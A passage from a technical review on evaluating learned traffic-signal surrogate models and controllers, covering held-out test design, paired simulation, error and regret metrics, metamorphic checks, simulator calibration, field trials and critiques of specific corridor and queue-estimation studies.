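| A band at the edge | Above 120 s | Accuracy for longer cycles than any in training |
| A demand band | X above 0.95 | Accuracy near and above capacity |
| A combination | Cycles under 80 s with more than 700 vehicles/h | A short cycle at the peak |
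| A complete plan | One set of cycle, greens and offsets, at every volume | Accuracy for a new plan |

The demand band uses the volume-to-capacity ratio X because withholding only high volumes would leave overloaded cases in the training data, wherever a moderate volume met a short green. The training data must also exclude every seed of a withheld scenario, and the withheld block should not be used to tune the model.

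Leaving a gap between the training and test data separates them more cleanly. Zacher and Lienkamp (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Learned Spatial Surrogates for Transit Accessibility*, trained a surrogate that predicts how a new bus network would change people's access to jobs, shops and services in Germany. They withheld the area within 35 km of Munich and a rural area in the north-east, and surrounded both with a 25.5 km buffer. A tester could do the same with cycle lengths by ending the training data at 110 seconds and starting the test data at 120.

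Traffic patterns have no obvious scale for measuring how much they differ, so *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) used a structural similarity index to choose test patterns of origins and destinations unlike those in training. On the least similar pattern, a controller trained on a single pattern caused more delay for two eastbound movements than conventional control optimised for that pattern. A controller trained on several patterns beat the conventional one on most movements.

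### Running the same vehicles under both plans

Simulated delay varies from run to run because vehicles arrive at different times and drivers differ. Running both plans with the same random seed, vehicles, departure times and driver characteristics removes much of this variation from the comparison.

Suppose delay under each plan has a standard deviation of 6 seconds between seeds, and the correlation between the plans is 0.8 because a seed that produces awkward arrivals increases delay under both. The variance of the difference is then 36 + 36 − 2 × 0.8 × 36 = 14.4, compared with 72 for unpaired runs. With ten seeds, the standard error of the average difference is 1.2 seconds if the runs are paired and 2.7 seconds if they are not. Unpaired runs would need five times as many seeds for the same precision. In Aharoni's study, all ten paired differences had the same sign in every comparison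 with the reference plan.

Averaging travel time over completed trips alone can make a worse plan look better. Suppose that under plan A all 1,000 vehicles finish, in 200 seconds on average. Under plan B, 800 finish in 180 seconds on average, and the other 200 have each spent 900 seconds in a queue when the simulation ends. Plan B looks better on completed trips, but its average over all vehicles is 324 seconds. Aharoni includes unfinished trips by dividing total time, including time spent waiting to enter the network, by the number of trips offered. Trips that the simulator removes or abandons continue to count until the end of the measurement hour.

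Using the same vehicles also means that drivers do not respond to the signal plan. *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming* (2026) instead simulates 60 days in which travel demand shifts along with the signal timing. A test of long-term effects would need to start with the same population under both plans and let the trips diverge.

### Scoring the predictions

Let d be the true delay for one traffic scenario under one plan, and p the predicted delay. For plans A and B, four scores are useful:

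- Level error: the average of |p − d| over all scenarios and plans. This is the ordinary mean absolute error.
- Effect error: the average of |(p_B − p_A) − (d_B − d_A)| over pairs of plans with the same traffic.
- Ranking: the share of pairs in which the model predicts less delay for the plan that really has less.
- Regret: the true delay of the plan the model prefers minus the true delay of the best plan available.

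The next table uses the earlier intersection with 12 seconds of lost time and treats delays from the delay formula as the true values. It adds two invented models and a peak with 5% more traffic.

| Vehicles/h per lane | Cycle (s) | True delay (s) | Model 1 (s) | Model 2 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 70 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 27.0 |
| 450 | 130 | 28.5 | 28.0 | 36.5 |
| 738 | 70 | 50.9 | 49.0 | 59.0 |
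| 738 | 130 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| 775 | 70 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 72.0 |
| 775 | 130 | 55.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |

Model 1 scores much better on the usual measures, with a level error of 2.4 seconds and an R² of 0.96, against about 8 seconds and 0.73 for Model 2. But it ranks only one of the three pairs of plans correctly, with an effect error of 4.8 seconds and an average regret of 3.9 seconds. Model 2 ranks all three correctly, with an effect error of 0.4 seconds and no regret. Model 1 predicts less delay under the 70-second cycle in every pair, which is right only off-peak. In the heaviest traffic, choosing that cycle adds 8.8 seconds to each driver's delay. Model 2 overestimates every delay by nearly the same amount, so its errors cancel when one plan's delay is subtracted from the other's. Model 1's errors at the peak have opposite signs, so the subtraction adds them together.

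An effect error is hard to interpret without a baseline. Here, a model that always predicts no difference between plans would have an effect error of 6.8 seconds, and Model 1's error is only 29% lower. Zacher and Lienkamp use a similar scale, on which a surrogate that always predicts "no change" has a skill of 0.

Ranking counts all mistakes equally, including harmless ones. At 738 vehicles per hour, the formula gives 46.0 seconds for a 90-second cycle and 46.1 for a 110-second one. Confusing the two would hardly matter, and in a simulation the difference would be too small to distinguish from noise. Regret reflects the size of the mistake, but it depends on which cycle lengths are compared. At 738 vehicles per hour, Model 2 has zero regret when the only choices are 70 and 130 seconds, but if 90 seconds were added and the model still ranked 130 first, its regret would be 2.1 seconds.

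The number of candidate plans also matters, because in a search through a thousand plans, the one with the lowest predicted delay is likely to be one whose delay the model underestimates. A realistic test of regret therefore searches as many plans as the city would, then simulates the plan with the lowest predicted delay.

### Checks that need no true delay

Some errors can be found without knowing the correct delay. The tester changes an input in a way whose effect has a known direction, then compares the predictions before and after. If a model predicts 26 seconds of delay for 720 vehicles per hour and 24 seconds for 756 with the same signal timing, at least one prediction is wrong, because delay should not fall as demand rises. Xie and colleagues automatically check that predicted delay does not fall when the flow ratio rises and does not rise when the green ratio does. Software engineers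 call this approach metamorphic testing. It takes little enough computation to run on thousands of inputs, including signal plans that nobody has simulated.

Zacher and Lienkamp show how much such checks can reveal beyond an error score. One of their eight rules required a bus stop without a connecting line to have less than a third of the benefit of a connected stop. Two of their models, with skills of 0.30 and 0.41, met this rule in less than 1% of cases. Adding disconnected stops, labelled as having zero benefit, to the training data raised the pass rate of one of these designs to 88% and slightly improved its skill. The same remedy failed for routes cut short after the first stretch, where the pass rate stayed below 1%, and it undid part of the earlier improvement.

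Passing a counterfactual test is weak evidence by itself that a model is robust. The tree model from the earlier comparison never breaks the rule that delay must not fall as volume rises, because it predicts a delay of 26.1 seconds however many vehicles arrive.

The rules can also be wrong, particularly when something assumed constant changes. *Delays at signalised intersections with exhaustive traffic control* (Boon, Adan and colleagues, 2014) models actuated signals that stay green until every queue in a group of movements is empty. Extra traffic on a busy movement therefore lengthens the green for a quiet one in the same group. If arrivals are even, each cycle has 12 seconds of lost time and the cross street's flow ratio is 0.2, then raising the busy movement's flow ratio from 0.2 to 0.5 lengthens the cycle from 20 to 40 seconds. The quiet movement's red grows only from 16 to 20 seconds,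 and its average delay falls from 6.4 to 5.0 seconds.

Even with fixed signal timing, the average delay at an intersection can fall when demand rises. If 700 vehicles in one stream wait 40 seconds each and 300 in another wait 10, the average is 31 seconds. Doubling the smaller stream and raising its delay to 11 seconds lowers the average to 26.6 seconds, although neither stream's delay has fallen.

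Congested networks are another exception. *Distributed Identification of Contracting and/or Monotone Network Dynamics* (2021) notes that some traffic models stop being monotone when certain nodes are congested. For example, more green time upstream of a full block can send vehicles into an intersection that they then obstruct. Cycle length has no such rule, because delay first falls and then rises as the cycle gets longer.

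Before concluding that a model has broken a rule, it makes sense to check that the rule holds in the calculation or simulator that supplies the correct answers. Zacher and Lienkamp did this for three of their rules by running the test scenes through the original routing calculation, which passed in every case where the effect was large enough to score. A traffic researcher could do the same with the traffic simulator.

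### What a simulator can certify

A good score in simulation shows only that the model matches the simulator. Engineers calibrate the simulator by adjusting its parameters until its counts and travel times agree with observations from the street. Those observations are usually collected under the existing signal plan, so a calibrated simulator can still predict traffic incorrectly under another plan.

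Suppose the street runs the 130-second cycle at the peak, with 738 vehicles per hour on each lane. One calibration uses 12 seconds of lost time per cycle and a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles per hour. Another uses 6 seconds and 1,713 vehicles per hour. Both give the same capacity, with delays of 48.1 and 46.5 seconds, so ordinary field data could hardly distinguish them. With a 70-second cycle, the delays are 50.9 and 39.0 seconds. A learned model could reproduce either calibration perfectly, even though the long cycle gives less delay under the first and the short cycle gives less under the second.

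Aharoni's simulator has this weakness. Its drivers lose almost no time when a queue starts to move, compared with the roughly two seconds assumed in engineering manuals. Aharoni warns that this can favour frequent phase changes. The simulator also has no pedestrian phases, and its vehicles do not reroute in congestion. Calibrating against at least two signal plans, or measuring lost time directly, would narrow the range of possible answers.

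*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a learned signal controller is used outside the simulator it was trained in. It divides the gap between simulation and street into four parts. Detectors may be noisy, broken or limited in range (observation). Signals may carry out a requested phase late or not at all (action). Vehicles may move differently than they did in the simulator (transition), and the city may care about emissions or safety as well as travel time (reward). A predictor faces similar problems when its input comes from a faulty detector or the controller does not run the plan as entered.

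*Sim2Signal* trains controllers in the CityFlow simulator and then runs them in a second simulator, SUMO, which stands in for the real street. The tests cover ten networks from five places in the United States, Germany and China. Simulating the street allowed each mismatch with the training conditions to be introduced separately. Every mismatch made the controllers perform worse, and delays of 20 to 60 seconds in carrying out a phase had the largest effect. Increases in travel time reached hundreds or even thousands of seconds. All runs used a single random seed, so small differences between methods are uncertain.

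The results from before any mismatch was introduced may matter more for testing predictors. Al Rafi and colleagues had calibrated the two simulators to agree, yet average travel times for the same controller still differed by 0.3 to 19 seconds. At one intersection in Cologne, the average was 42 seconds in CityFlow and 55 in SUMO. These differences are small compared with the gaps the mismatches caused, but choosing between a 70- and a 130-second cycle at the ordinary peak made a difference of only 2.8 seconds. Some of the disagreement would probably cancel out when two plans are compared, but this is not guaranteed. Repeating a test in a second simulator, or with slower and more cautious drivers, would show whether the plans still rank in the same order.

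### Trials on the street

Only a field trial includes the real drivers, detectors and controllers. Field trials usually compare measurements before and after a change. For example, *Coping with Large Traffic Volumes in Schedule-Driven Traffic Signal Control* (2019) compared, at 23 intersections in Pittsburgh, three weekday rush hours under an existing adaptive controller with three under a new version the following week. Average queues were 15% shorter under the new version. With three days of data for each version, slightly lighter traffic in the second week could explain some of the reduction.

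FHWA's *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* notes that months often pass between the "before" and "after" measurements, while demand changes and the old timings become about 3% worse per year. The measured gain also depends heavily on the quality of the old plan. Some reports of very large gains, such as 90% fewer stops, compared a new system with badly outdated timings. *Comparison of Before–After Versus Off–On Adaptive Traffic Control Evaluations* reports that so much had changed in Park City, Utah, by the time of the "after" study, including the addition of two signals, that the evaluators instead compared traffic with the new system switched off and on.

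FHWA considers on/off trials more defensible scientifically but harder to justify politically, because switching off a new system looks imprudent to the public. Mesa, Arizona, allowed one for about 30 days. In one comparison from that trial, travel times on two of six route pairs were somewhat more reliable under the older coordinated plans, and differences on the other four were negligible.

A switchback trial also randomizes the plan for each period. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021), which concerns data networks, describes the main trade-off. Short periods suffer from carryover, such as a queue that forms under one plan and remains under the next, but a trial has room for fewer long periods. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) deals with carryover by discarding data from a "burn-in" stretch after each switch. Changing signal plans overnight lets queues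 clear, but drivers who have adopted a new route may keep using it for weeks.

Small effects take a long time to measure. If average peak delay has a day-to-day standard deviation of 6 seconds, ten days under each plan give a standard error of 2.7 seconds for the difference between plans. That is enough to detect the 8.8-second difference in the heavy peak, but not the 2.8-second difference in the ordinary peak. Reducing the standard error to 1 second would take 72 weekdays per plan, or more than half a year in total.

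Using many intersections at once can help. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) found that coordinating the assignments across units and time periods gave much more precise estimates than randomising them independently. Neighbouring signals affect each other, so a city would have to switch whole corridors together. Staggered retiming is easier to arrange. The city retimes its corridors one after another, preferably in random order, and compares them with those still waiting. If delay falls by 12% on the retimed corridors and by 5% on the others over the same months, the new timings account for roughly 7 percentage points of the drop.

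Cities also change their signals by accident. In *Systematic Data Driven Detection of Unintentional Changes in Traffic Light Plans*, Rottenstreich, Karliner and colleagues (2024) examined real changes in cycle length in ten cities with more than 9,900 intersections and found that many increased delay. Unintended changes could be useful for testing predictors because nobody chose them in response to traffic.

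To test a predictor in any of these trials, engineers must record its forecast for each plan in advance, then compare the predicted difference between the plans with the measured one.

### Beijing's 19%

In June 2026, Beijing Daily reported on an AI system that controls the signals at 19 junctions in Beijing's Haidian district (北京日报, 2026, *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%*). After the system began operating, a congestion index fell by about 19% and speeds rose by about 21% at 13 of those junctions, in the Sidaokou area. The system analyses traffic volumes and queues and can generate about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds.

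The report gives no dates for the comparison and no figures for similar junctions without the system. Congestion may have been falling anyway. In August, *北京重点路段、路口高峰时段交通拥堵指数同比下降9.1%* (Beijing News, 新京报, 2026) quoted the traffic police as saying that peak congestion at key roads and junctions across the city was 9.1% lower than a year earlier. If the same trend applied in Sidaokou, the remaining fall would be about 11%, but the two figures may use different indices and periods.

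The baseline was also weak. Beijing Daily describes the traditional signals as running the same timing 24 hours a day, so simply having separate plans for peak and quiet hours might have achieved part of the improvement.

Even if the new signals caused the whole 19%, the figure would not show how accurately the system predicts a plan's effects. At most one of the 200 candidates runs at a time, so the delay under the others remains unknown. A poor predictor could choose a mediocre plan every time and still beat a fixed plan. The operators could learn more by saving the predicted delay for both the old plan and the chosen one each morning, then running the old plan on randomly selected days.

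## Models that take signal timing as an input: the test results

Only a simulator can run all 200 candidate plans for the same morning. Researchers can therefore train a model on thousands of simulated plans and compare its predictions with the simulated outcomes. A University of Florida group has built a series of such models since *InterTwin*, and its paper on a whole corridor reports errors by cycle length, traffic volume and green time.

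### From single intersections to a corridor

*Graph Attention Network for Lane-Wise and Topology-Invariant Intersection Traffic Simulation* (Yousefzadeh, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) models one intersection at a time. Its graph has a node for each lane and a link wherever a vehicle can cross from an incoming lane to an outgoing one. Each incoming lane carries its stop-line detector counts in five-second steps. Each link carries the signal states, the turning ratios and settings for driving behaviour, such as the minimum gap between vehicles. The network learns to predict the counts for the outgoing lanes, which are left blank in the input. A second network works backwards from the stop line to estimate the traffic about 500 metres upstream.

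Graph attention determines how much each incoming lane contributes to the estimate. The network computes a score for every linked pair of lanes, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2 and 1 become weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Because the network computes the weights from current data rather than a fixed list of lanes, it can serve intersections with different layouts.

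*MTDT* adds two convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the time axis. One estimates the maximum queue for each phase from the outgoing counts, the stop-line counts, the signal states and three driving settings. The other uses the upstream counts in the same way to estimate the distribution of travel times. After training on 22,000 simulation records from eight intersections, the model had an average queue error of 9.6 metres. Training on a single intersection halved the error to 4.8 metres, so using one model for several layouts made the queue estimates less accurate.

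A city can't test a new plan by just entering it into either of these models because, as with *InterTwin*, counts near the signal already depend on the plan that was running. Old counts combined with new signal times would show vehicles crossing on red. This is one reason Yousefzadeh and colleagues estimate the upstream traffic. To choose a plan, they propose feeding that traffic back into SUMO and simulating each candidate.

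The corridor model, TGDT, avoids most of this problem by starting from the traffic that enters the corridor. It has four modules, described by Yousefzadeh and colleagues:

- The inflow module takes five-minute volumes from the side roads and fills in the volumes between intersections.
- The travel-time module combines these volumes with the cycle length, offsets and maximum greens, and predicts travel time in both directions.
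- The queue and waiting-time modules build on what the travel-time module has learned and make a prediction for each phase at each intersection.

Each module has its own error function, and training updates the modules one after another. One input, the traffic density on the links between intersections, may still depend on the signal plan. If density means the vehicles actually on the road, it would rise whenever a plan made queues longer, and a user asking about a new plan would not know its value in advance.

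### The case for broad coverage

The argument for these models is that if the training data are varied enough, a new timing plan will resemble plans the model has already seen. Each simulation for the single-intersection model and MTDT used a random cycle length between 120 and 240 seconds, a random offset for each intersection, and a random division of the cycle between the main road and the cross street. Half of the simulations used routes inferred from real detector and GPS data, and the other half used random routes and between zero and twice the usual number of vehicles.

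Random signal plans avoid a problem in a city's own records, where cycle length is confounded with demand. They also let the model interpolate rather than extrapolate when it is given a plan within the range they cover.

The other advantage is speed. At the rates given for TGDT, the earlier design with 8,000 runs would take the model less than eight minutes, while a simulator on 100 processors would take more than eight hours. But the training data also come from the simulator, and producing 50,000 hours of simulation at the same rate takes more than two days on those processors. The model therefore saves computing time overall only if a city evaluates more than about 50,000 scenarios for the corridor. The model might still be worthwhile for a city that wants answers within minutes.

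Some evidence suggests that variety in the data helps. The single-intersection model's average error for outgoing traffic was 0.22 vehicles per lane every five seconds with random routes and 0.32 with realistic ones. Yousefzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the narrower range of the realistic data. However, the two figures come from different test sets, and the random traffic may have been easier to predict. Another design, GraphSAGE, had errors of 0.07 and 0.08. The researchers preferred graph attention because they expected it to generalise better to unseen traffic, but they did not compare the two designs on an intersection or a range of signal plans kept out of training.

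The training scenarios also cover only cycles of 120–240 seconds, which excludes the 70- and 90-second cycles in the earlier examples, and they never vary the phase order or the yellow and red times. Even a large sample includes few examples of each possible timing plan for a corridor. With eight intersections, seven offsets can vary relative to the first. If each offset can take four values, a quarter of a cycle apart, there are 16,384 combinations, so 35,000 training scenarios would include each one about twice, across all demand levels and green times. This may be enough if each signal mostly affects its neighbours, as it does until queues spill back.

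Severe congestion can also stay rare in such a sample. In the *MTDT* data, 62% of the samples had a maximum queue under 80 metres and only 3% had one over 200 metres. The average error was 3.0 metres for queues under 40 metres and 15.3 metres for those over 200. Relative to queue length, the error is smaller for the long queues, but those are the ones a city would most want to predict accurately.

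### TGDT's robustness test

Yousefzadeh and colleagues used over 50,000 simulated hours of traffic on the Florida corridor. They trained TGDT on 70% of the cases, tuned it on 15% and tested it on the remaining 15% (about 7,500 cases). They then sorted the test cases into groups. The table shows the average queue error, presumably in metres as in MTDT, and the percentage error in travel time along the corridor.

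| Test cases | Queue MAE | Travel-time MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle under 160 s | 20.1 | 3.3% |
| Cycle 160–200 s | 21.0 | 2.7% |
| Cycle 200 s and over | 22.0 | 2.6% |
| Under 700 vehicles | 18.4 | 1.6% |
| 700–900 vehicles | 24.1 | 4.5% |
| Over 900 vehicles | 25.8 | 5.0% |
| Maximum green under 25% of the cycle | 21.3 | 5.1% |
| Maximum green 25–50% | 21.0 | 2.8% |
| Maximum green over 50% | 24.2 | 3.8% |
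| All cases | 21.1 | 2.5% |

The paper describes the effects of both cycle length and volume as minimal. That is fair for cycle length, where the queue error rises by about 10% and the travel-time error falls slightly, but not for volume. There, the queue error rises by 40%, which could partly reflect longer queues, but the travel-time error triples even though it is measured as a percentage of the trip time. For a 20-minute trip, the typical westbound time, the error grows from about 19 seconds to 60. By comparison, in the ordinary peak considered earlier, choosing between two cycle lengths changed delay by 2.8 seconds at one intersection, which would add up to only 22 seconds over eight.

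Heavy traffic alone does not explain the tripling, because FDGNN, an earlier travel-time model from the same research group, had an error of 2.7% in the lowest volume group and 2.2% in the highest. TGDT does better on another measure, root mean squared error as a share of the range of travel times. This rises only from 2.3% to 2.9% and is lower than FDGNN's at every volume.

The volume groups are based on how many vehicles completed a trip along the corridor in one direction, not on demand. If the corridor jams, few vehicles finish, so the case can end up in the low-volume group even if many tried to enter. The travel times also include only completed trips, which leaves out vehicles still stuck at the end. The test therefore gives little information about oversaturated traffic, where demand most exceeds the number of vehicles served.

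A more basic limitation is that the paper does not mention withholding any range of cycle lengths, volumes or green times from training. The test groups appear to come from the same distribution as the training data. If cycle lengths were spread evenly between 120 and 240 seconds, as in the same team's earlier work, about 11,700 of the 35,000 training cases would have cycles of 200 seconds or more. The error of 22.0 for that group would then show that TGDT had no particular weakness on long cycles like those in its training data, but not how it would perform on cycles longer than any in training.

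The researchers could run the stricter test without new simulations by removing every case with a cycle of at least 200 seconds from the training data, retraining the model and comparing its error on those cases with 22.0. By contrast, Xie and colleagues excluded 3,644 oversaturated samples when they developed their delay equations.

The published test also scores each scenario separately. It has no pairs of timing plans run on the same traffic, so it doesn't show whether TGDT predicts the difference between two plans or picks the better one.

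Some of the figures need checking before anyone relies on them. In the comparison with *MTDT*, the queue errors for low, medium and high cycle lengths are 30.0, 38.4 and 40.4. The same three values appear for low, medium and high green shares, and the other three error measures also repeat across the two groupings. The groupings sort the cases differently, so at least one set is almost certainly a copying mistake. TGDT's overall travel-time error of 2.5% is also lower than the error in each of the three cycle-length groups, which is impossible for an average because those groups together include every test case.

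The text and the table also disagree in places. The text gives a maximum error of 1.5 vehicles for five-minute volumes, but the average error in the table is 5.3. The text also says that a higher share of green improves most of the measures, but the queue error is highest in the group with the most green. In *MTDT*, too, the text describes queue estimates as better when the main road gets less green, but the table shows the error falling from 12.1 to 8.7 metres as the main road's share rises. Small differences between groups are therefore not reliable evidence of robustness, although these problems don't mean that the models are poor.

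### A queue estimator in heavier traffic

An older and much smaller study did test a model outside its training range. Ehlers (2019), in *Traffic Queue Length and Pressure Estimation for Road Networks*, used a neural network to estimate the queue length and number of vehicles on each of 120 lanes in a simulated street grid. For each lane, the neural network received detector counts, speeds and occupancy, whether the light was green, and a queue estimate from a conventional method. That method needs no training and calculates the queue from the time at which the wave of departing vehicles reaches an upstream detector.

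Ehlers trained the network on simulations in which 2.5 vehicles entered the grid per second, then tested it with 3.33 per second, a third more. Ehlers trained a second version on simulations with rates between 2.22 and 4 vehicles per second.

| Training rate (vehicles/s) | Test rate (vehicles/s) | Queue error, network (m) | Queue error, conventional (m) | Error in vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
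| 2.5 | 2.5 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 3.33 | 31.5 | 56.2 | 5.9 |
| 2.22–4 | 3.33 | 24.7 | 56.2 | 3.8 |

In the heavier traffic, the first version's queue error more than tripled, and its estimates of vehicle numbers became unstable on 16 lanes, rising far above the true values. An average could easily have hidden this instability, because the other 104 lanes remained stable. Training on several rates reduced the number of unstable lanes to five.

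The conventional method's error also tripled, although it had no training range that the new conditions could fall outside. Much of the rise from 9.2 to 31.5 metres must therefore have come from the traffic itself, which had longer queues and more frequent stop-and-go movement, rather than from unfamiliar data. The Florida tests have no comparable control.

The improvement from mixed training is hard to interpret because the second version learned from 180 simulations and the first from 125, so it had more data as well as more varied data. Its training range also included the test rate, so the test only required interpolation. Ehlers did not test it above 4 vehicles per second, where it might have become unstable again. On one left-turn lane shown in detail, mixed training left the queue error at about 77 metres but cut the error in the number of vehicles from 13.9 to 4.4. Ehlers also announced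 a test with different signal cycles, but the results cover only different arrival rates.

Results for signal controllers are similar. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, the controller trained on several demand patterns usually coped better with new patterns than the one trained on a single pattern. But on some unseen patterns the two were about equal, and for some turning movements with little traffic the single-pattern controller did slightly better.

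### What newer tests withheld

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test learned traffic models under changed conditions. Each changes a different condition, and none withholds a range of signal plans from training.

*A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction* tests incidents on a proper hold-out, the thirty Nashville blockage locations described earlier. The overall error of 13.62% was higher than the error at most locations, which was between 7 and 9%. At one location it reached 63.94%. The model receives a single on/off blockage indicator for the whole network, so the blockage's location must be inferred from the traffic counts, which may explain some of the large errors.

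The Nashville model also needs 15 minutes of counts before it can make a forecast, so a user who wants to compare possible blockages in advance would still have to simulate the beginning of each one. All simulations cover the same two morning hours, and the tests include no demand level or signal plan withheld from training. A version trained on several demand levels was still in progress.

*Generalising Travel Time Prediction To Varying Route Choices In Urban Networks* presents GenTTP, a model that predicts total travel time when vehicles' route choices change. The researchers simulated the same 1,034 vehicles in Ingolstadt, Germany, 1,000 times. Origins, destinations and departure times stayed fixed, and only the routes changed, with four options for each vehicle. GenTTP combines the recent traffic in each of 195 areas with the planned routes of departing vehicles. It predicts the traffic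 ten seconds ahead, feeds the prediction back in and repeats this until the end of the simulation, then adds up the total travel time.

| Model | Receives planned routes | Average flow error (vehicles) | Error in total travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenTTP, attention version | Yes | 2.64 | 10.3% |
| GenTTP, simpler version | Yes | 2.52 | 12% |
| STAEformer | No | 2.64 | 18.7% |
| ADGCRN | No | 2.71 | 76% |
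| Graph WaveNet | No | 2.70 | 82.7% |

These results show that a model's ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on what-if questions. The average flow errors differ by less than 8%, while the errors in total travel time range from 10 to 83%. STAEformer and the attention version of GenTTP have the same flow error, but only GenTTP correctly predicted which route choices would cause more congestion. Graph WaveNet's predictions of total travel time were almost unrelated to the true values.

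GenTTP was not tested far from its training data. The researchers generated route choices on a regular grid of probabilities, ranging from an even mix to nearly everyone preferring one option, and split the data 70/10/20 into training, test and validation sets. They call these patterns out-of-distribution because historical records rarely contain them, but the training set covers the same grid as the test set. The paper also doesn't state whether whole simulations or single ten-second steps were assigned to each set. If single steps were assigned, nearly identical moments from one simulation could be in both the training and test sets.

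The Florida group has meanwhile turned to models of individual road users. *Enactor* (2026) describes learned "world models" as an alternative to hand-written simulation rules. These models generate traffic by repeatedly predicting the next state. In *PhaseShift*, Ranjan, Kumik and colleagues (2026) apply a related approach to camera recordings from five Florida intersections. Their model predicts the path of one vehicle from its recent movement, surrounding road users and the current signals.

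Each of the five intersections was left out in turn, and a model trained on the other four was compared with one trained only on the omitted intersection. For ten-second predictions, the model trained elsewhere was more accurate at four of the five intersections. For two-second predictions, it was less accurate at four. The exception at ten seconds was a small intersection in Gainesville, where its average distance from the true path was 2.93 metres, compared with 2.56 metres for the locally trained model. Both figures use the best of six predicted paths.

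That intersection had the most unusual signal timing. Its movements had green for 46% of the cycle on average, compared with 20 to 28% elsewhere. The unfamiliar timing may explain the model's result there, but the intersection also had the least traffic and the fewest turning movements, and five sites are too few to separate these explanations. Ranjan and colleagues make no claim about the cause.

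*PhaseShift* provides good evidence that varied training data helps. At the busiest Gainesville intersection, replacing a fifth of the local training examples with examples from the other four sites cut the ten-second error by 66%, without increasing the total number of examples. One reason may be that the local examples covered only about 19 signal cycles. During testing, though, only one vehicle is simulated, so it can't form a queue. The other road users and the signals follow the recording, so the tests don't measure how well the model predicts the way traffic would move if the lights had changed at another time.

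*AI Optimisation for Corridor Performance* (Sarvi, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) combined an LSTM forecaster with a simulation of 28 signalised intersections in Melbourne. The researchers simulated 36 scenarios, including new signal timings, speed limits and road closures. They trained the forecaster on real Melbourne data, then tested it on simulated traffic in 12 cases without retraining it. This is a demanding test because the model had not seen any simulated traffic during training.

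The LSTM receives only recent speeds or volumes, the day, the time and the free-flow speed. In the two-hour simulations, signal changes took effect after the first hour, so a forecast made at that moment could not reflect them. In a second version of the test, the model also received measurements from the forecast period as they became available, so it could react to a new signal plan but not anticipate it.

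When several intersections in the simulation switched from actuated to fixed timing in the morning peak, average speed fell by 8.2%, but average volume fell by only 1.6%. A model that forecasts volume could therefore remain fairly accurate while missing a noticeable slowdown. Its errors in the changed scenarios would also include any mismatch between the simulator and the real Melbourne data. Comparing them with its errors in the unchanged simulation would show how much error the new signal timing added.

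## Building traffic theory into a learned model

Most of the models tested so far learned how queues behave from examples alone. An obvious way to make a model more robust is to build in what traffic engineers already know about queues. The argument for doing so assumes that delay follows known regularities, such as rising with traffic and falling with green time, and that a model constrained to follow them cannot make large errors outside its training data.

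The regularities mostly hold for a single approach with fixed signal timings, although some failed in the earlier examples of actuated signals and blocked intersections. It is much less clear that obeying them keeps a model accurate. That depends on how much a given rule narrows the possible predictions for the unfamiliar case.

### Ratio inputs

The simplest method is to give a model ratios instead of raw counts. Suppose the training data cover single lanes with up to 850 vehicles per hour, and an engineer needs a prediction for a two-lane approach with 1,440. The count is far outside the training range, but the flow ratio is 0.4, the same as for 720 vehicles in one lane, so the training data for a model that uses flow ratios include similar cases. When Xie and colleagues replaced volume and green time with the flow ratio and green ratio in their search for a delay equation, the average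 R² on ordinary test data rose from about 0.64 to 0.83.

Ratios don't help when a lane is overloaded, because 990 vehicles per hour in the example lane is still 10% more than its capacity. They also require a value for saturation flow, and the usual assumption of 1,800 vehicles per hour can be wrong. If a lane actually discharges 1,600, the flow ratio for 720 vehicles is 0.45 instead of 0.40, and the delay formula gives 36 seconds instead of 26. The model's coefficients can compensate for this error only if they were fitted at that site.

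### Monotonic networks

In *Physics-Constrained Neural ODEs for Learning Traffic Dynamics and Trajectories*, Bogatov Wilkman, Johansson and Barreau (2026) used a monotonic network to learn how a car's speed depends on the density of traffic around it. The output of a monotonic network can only move in one direction as its input rises. A neural network repeatedly computes weighted sums and passes them through a fixed curve, so if every weight is positive and the curve always rises, the output rises with the input. The researchers keep each weight w positive by replacing it with √(w² + ε), where ε is a tiny constant. They then flip and rescale the output so that speed equals the free speed on an empty road and zero when cars are bumper to bumper.

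The network was trained on nine cars following a probe vehicle along 125 metres of road, using only each car's entry and exit times. On one simulated dataset, a network with the same fixed endpoints but no monotonicity matched the exit times slightly better, but its error along the route was twice as large. On recordings of real cars on a ring road, both networks misplaced a car by up to 17 metres. Drivers there kept different gaps at similar speeds, which a single speed curve cannot represent.

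Outside the observed densities, the network's structure alone determines its prediction. In another simulation, the network correctly estimated that traffic begins to slow down at 0.26 of the maximum density, although the data contained no densities below 0.3. It succeeded because the simulated drivers followed a curve with the same kind of bend that the researchers had built into the network.

Speed is also an easier case than delay, because theory gives its value at both ends of the density range. If cars are crawling at a density of 0.95, their speed can only fall between there and zero as density rises. Delay has no upper limit, so a model can obey the rule and still predict far too little delay in heavy traffic, as the tree model did in the earlier comparison.

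### Physics in the training objective

The training error of a physics-informed network includes a penalty for predictions that violate a physical law. For traffic, that law is usually conservation of vehicles. If 20 vehicles enter a stretch of road in a minute and 15 leave, the number on it must rise by 5.

Lazareva and Tarakanov (2026), in *When Does Physics Beat Data?*, used this law to estimate traffic density between sensors on freeways. They withheld data from some sensors and compared the estimates with the densities those sensors measured. The table gives the errors for the US-101 freeway as a fraction of the true densities.

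| Method | 30% of sensors withheld | 70% withheld | 90% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with conservation law | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.351 |
| Network without it | 0.203 | 0.303 | 0.569 |
| Interpolation from nearest neighbours | 0.192 | 0.251 | 0.445 |

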